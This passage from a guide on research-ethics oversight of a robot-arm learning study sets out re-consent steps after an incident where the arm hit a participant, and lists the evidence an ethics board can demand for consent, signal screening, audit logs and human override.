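After an incident, the team has to keep its promise to tell participants about significant new findings. US rules don't use the term "re-consent", but SACHRP's *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020) defines it as repeating the whole consent process with a new form that replaces the old one. It distinguishes this from telling participants something new and giving them a chance to leave, and advises boards to choose the method that burdens participants least. It also quotes a stricter international guideline from the health research body CIOMS, which requires researchers to renew consent after any substantive change to the study's conditions or procedures, or when new information could affect participants' willingness to continue.

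NIH's *Communicating New Information to Currently Enrolled Research Subjects* (2026) reproduces SACHRP's framework as a table for boards. If the news is urgent and recruitment is still open, researchers should tell participants immediately, in person or by phone, and record that they did so. They should then get a signed addendum from existing participants if the change is significant, or full consent from everyone if it is major, meaning that it alters the overall balance of risk and benefit. If the intervention is complete, a documented conversation is enough.

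An increase in the frequency or size of a known risk is among the examples that HHS lists of news that participants should hear. For the handover study, this suggests the following:

| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The participant whose knuckles the cup hit | An explanation the same day, and a full new consent form if she wants to come back |
| The six people who have not had their sessions | A revised form to sign before they meet the arm |
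| The three people who have finished | A phone call, which the team records |
| The thirty online participants | No new consent, because their own risk has not changed, but a short account of what happened if the team promised updates |

The revised form should explain that the arm once sped up after an update and what the team has done about it. If the participant who was hit decides not to return, the team should ask her separately for permission to train on the recording of her session.

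### Evidence for the board

A board that reads only the study plan learns what the team intends to do. It can ask for more, because the eCFR rules let it observe the consent process and the research, send someone else to observe them, and invite outside experts to help. For each safeguard, it should ask to see a document, a test result and a demonstration:

| Safeguard | Document | Test result | Demonstration |
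|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | The form, with a list of every signal the team captures | The share of pilot participants who understood that the arm might not forget their choices | A researcher switches off the camera mid-session, and the learner stops receiving scores from it |
| Detection of careless or hostile signals | Exclusion and appeal rules, dated before recruitment | How many attentive, careless and dissenting pilot participants the checks flagged | A reviewer judges an invented case without knowing which handovers the person preferred |
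| Audit log | The retention periods, and the name of the outsider who holds the hashes | The result of a replay test by someone who did not run the training | Someone alters one entry in a copy of the log, and the check finds it |
| Human override | The stopping rules, and the names of those who can halt and resume learning | The drill results, including the slowest person's response time | A board member stops the moving arm, and the team then restores an earlier checkpoint |

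For an online study with no robot, the board can accept the documents and a few test results. If a study puts people within reach of a machine, the board should at least insist on watching the team restore an earlier checkpoint. This takes perhaps half an hour, and a team that can't do it in front of the board is unlikely to manage it after someone is hurt.
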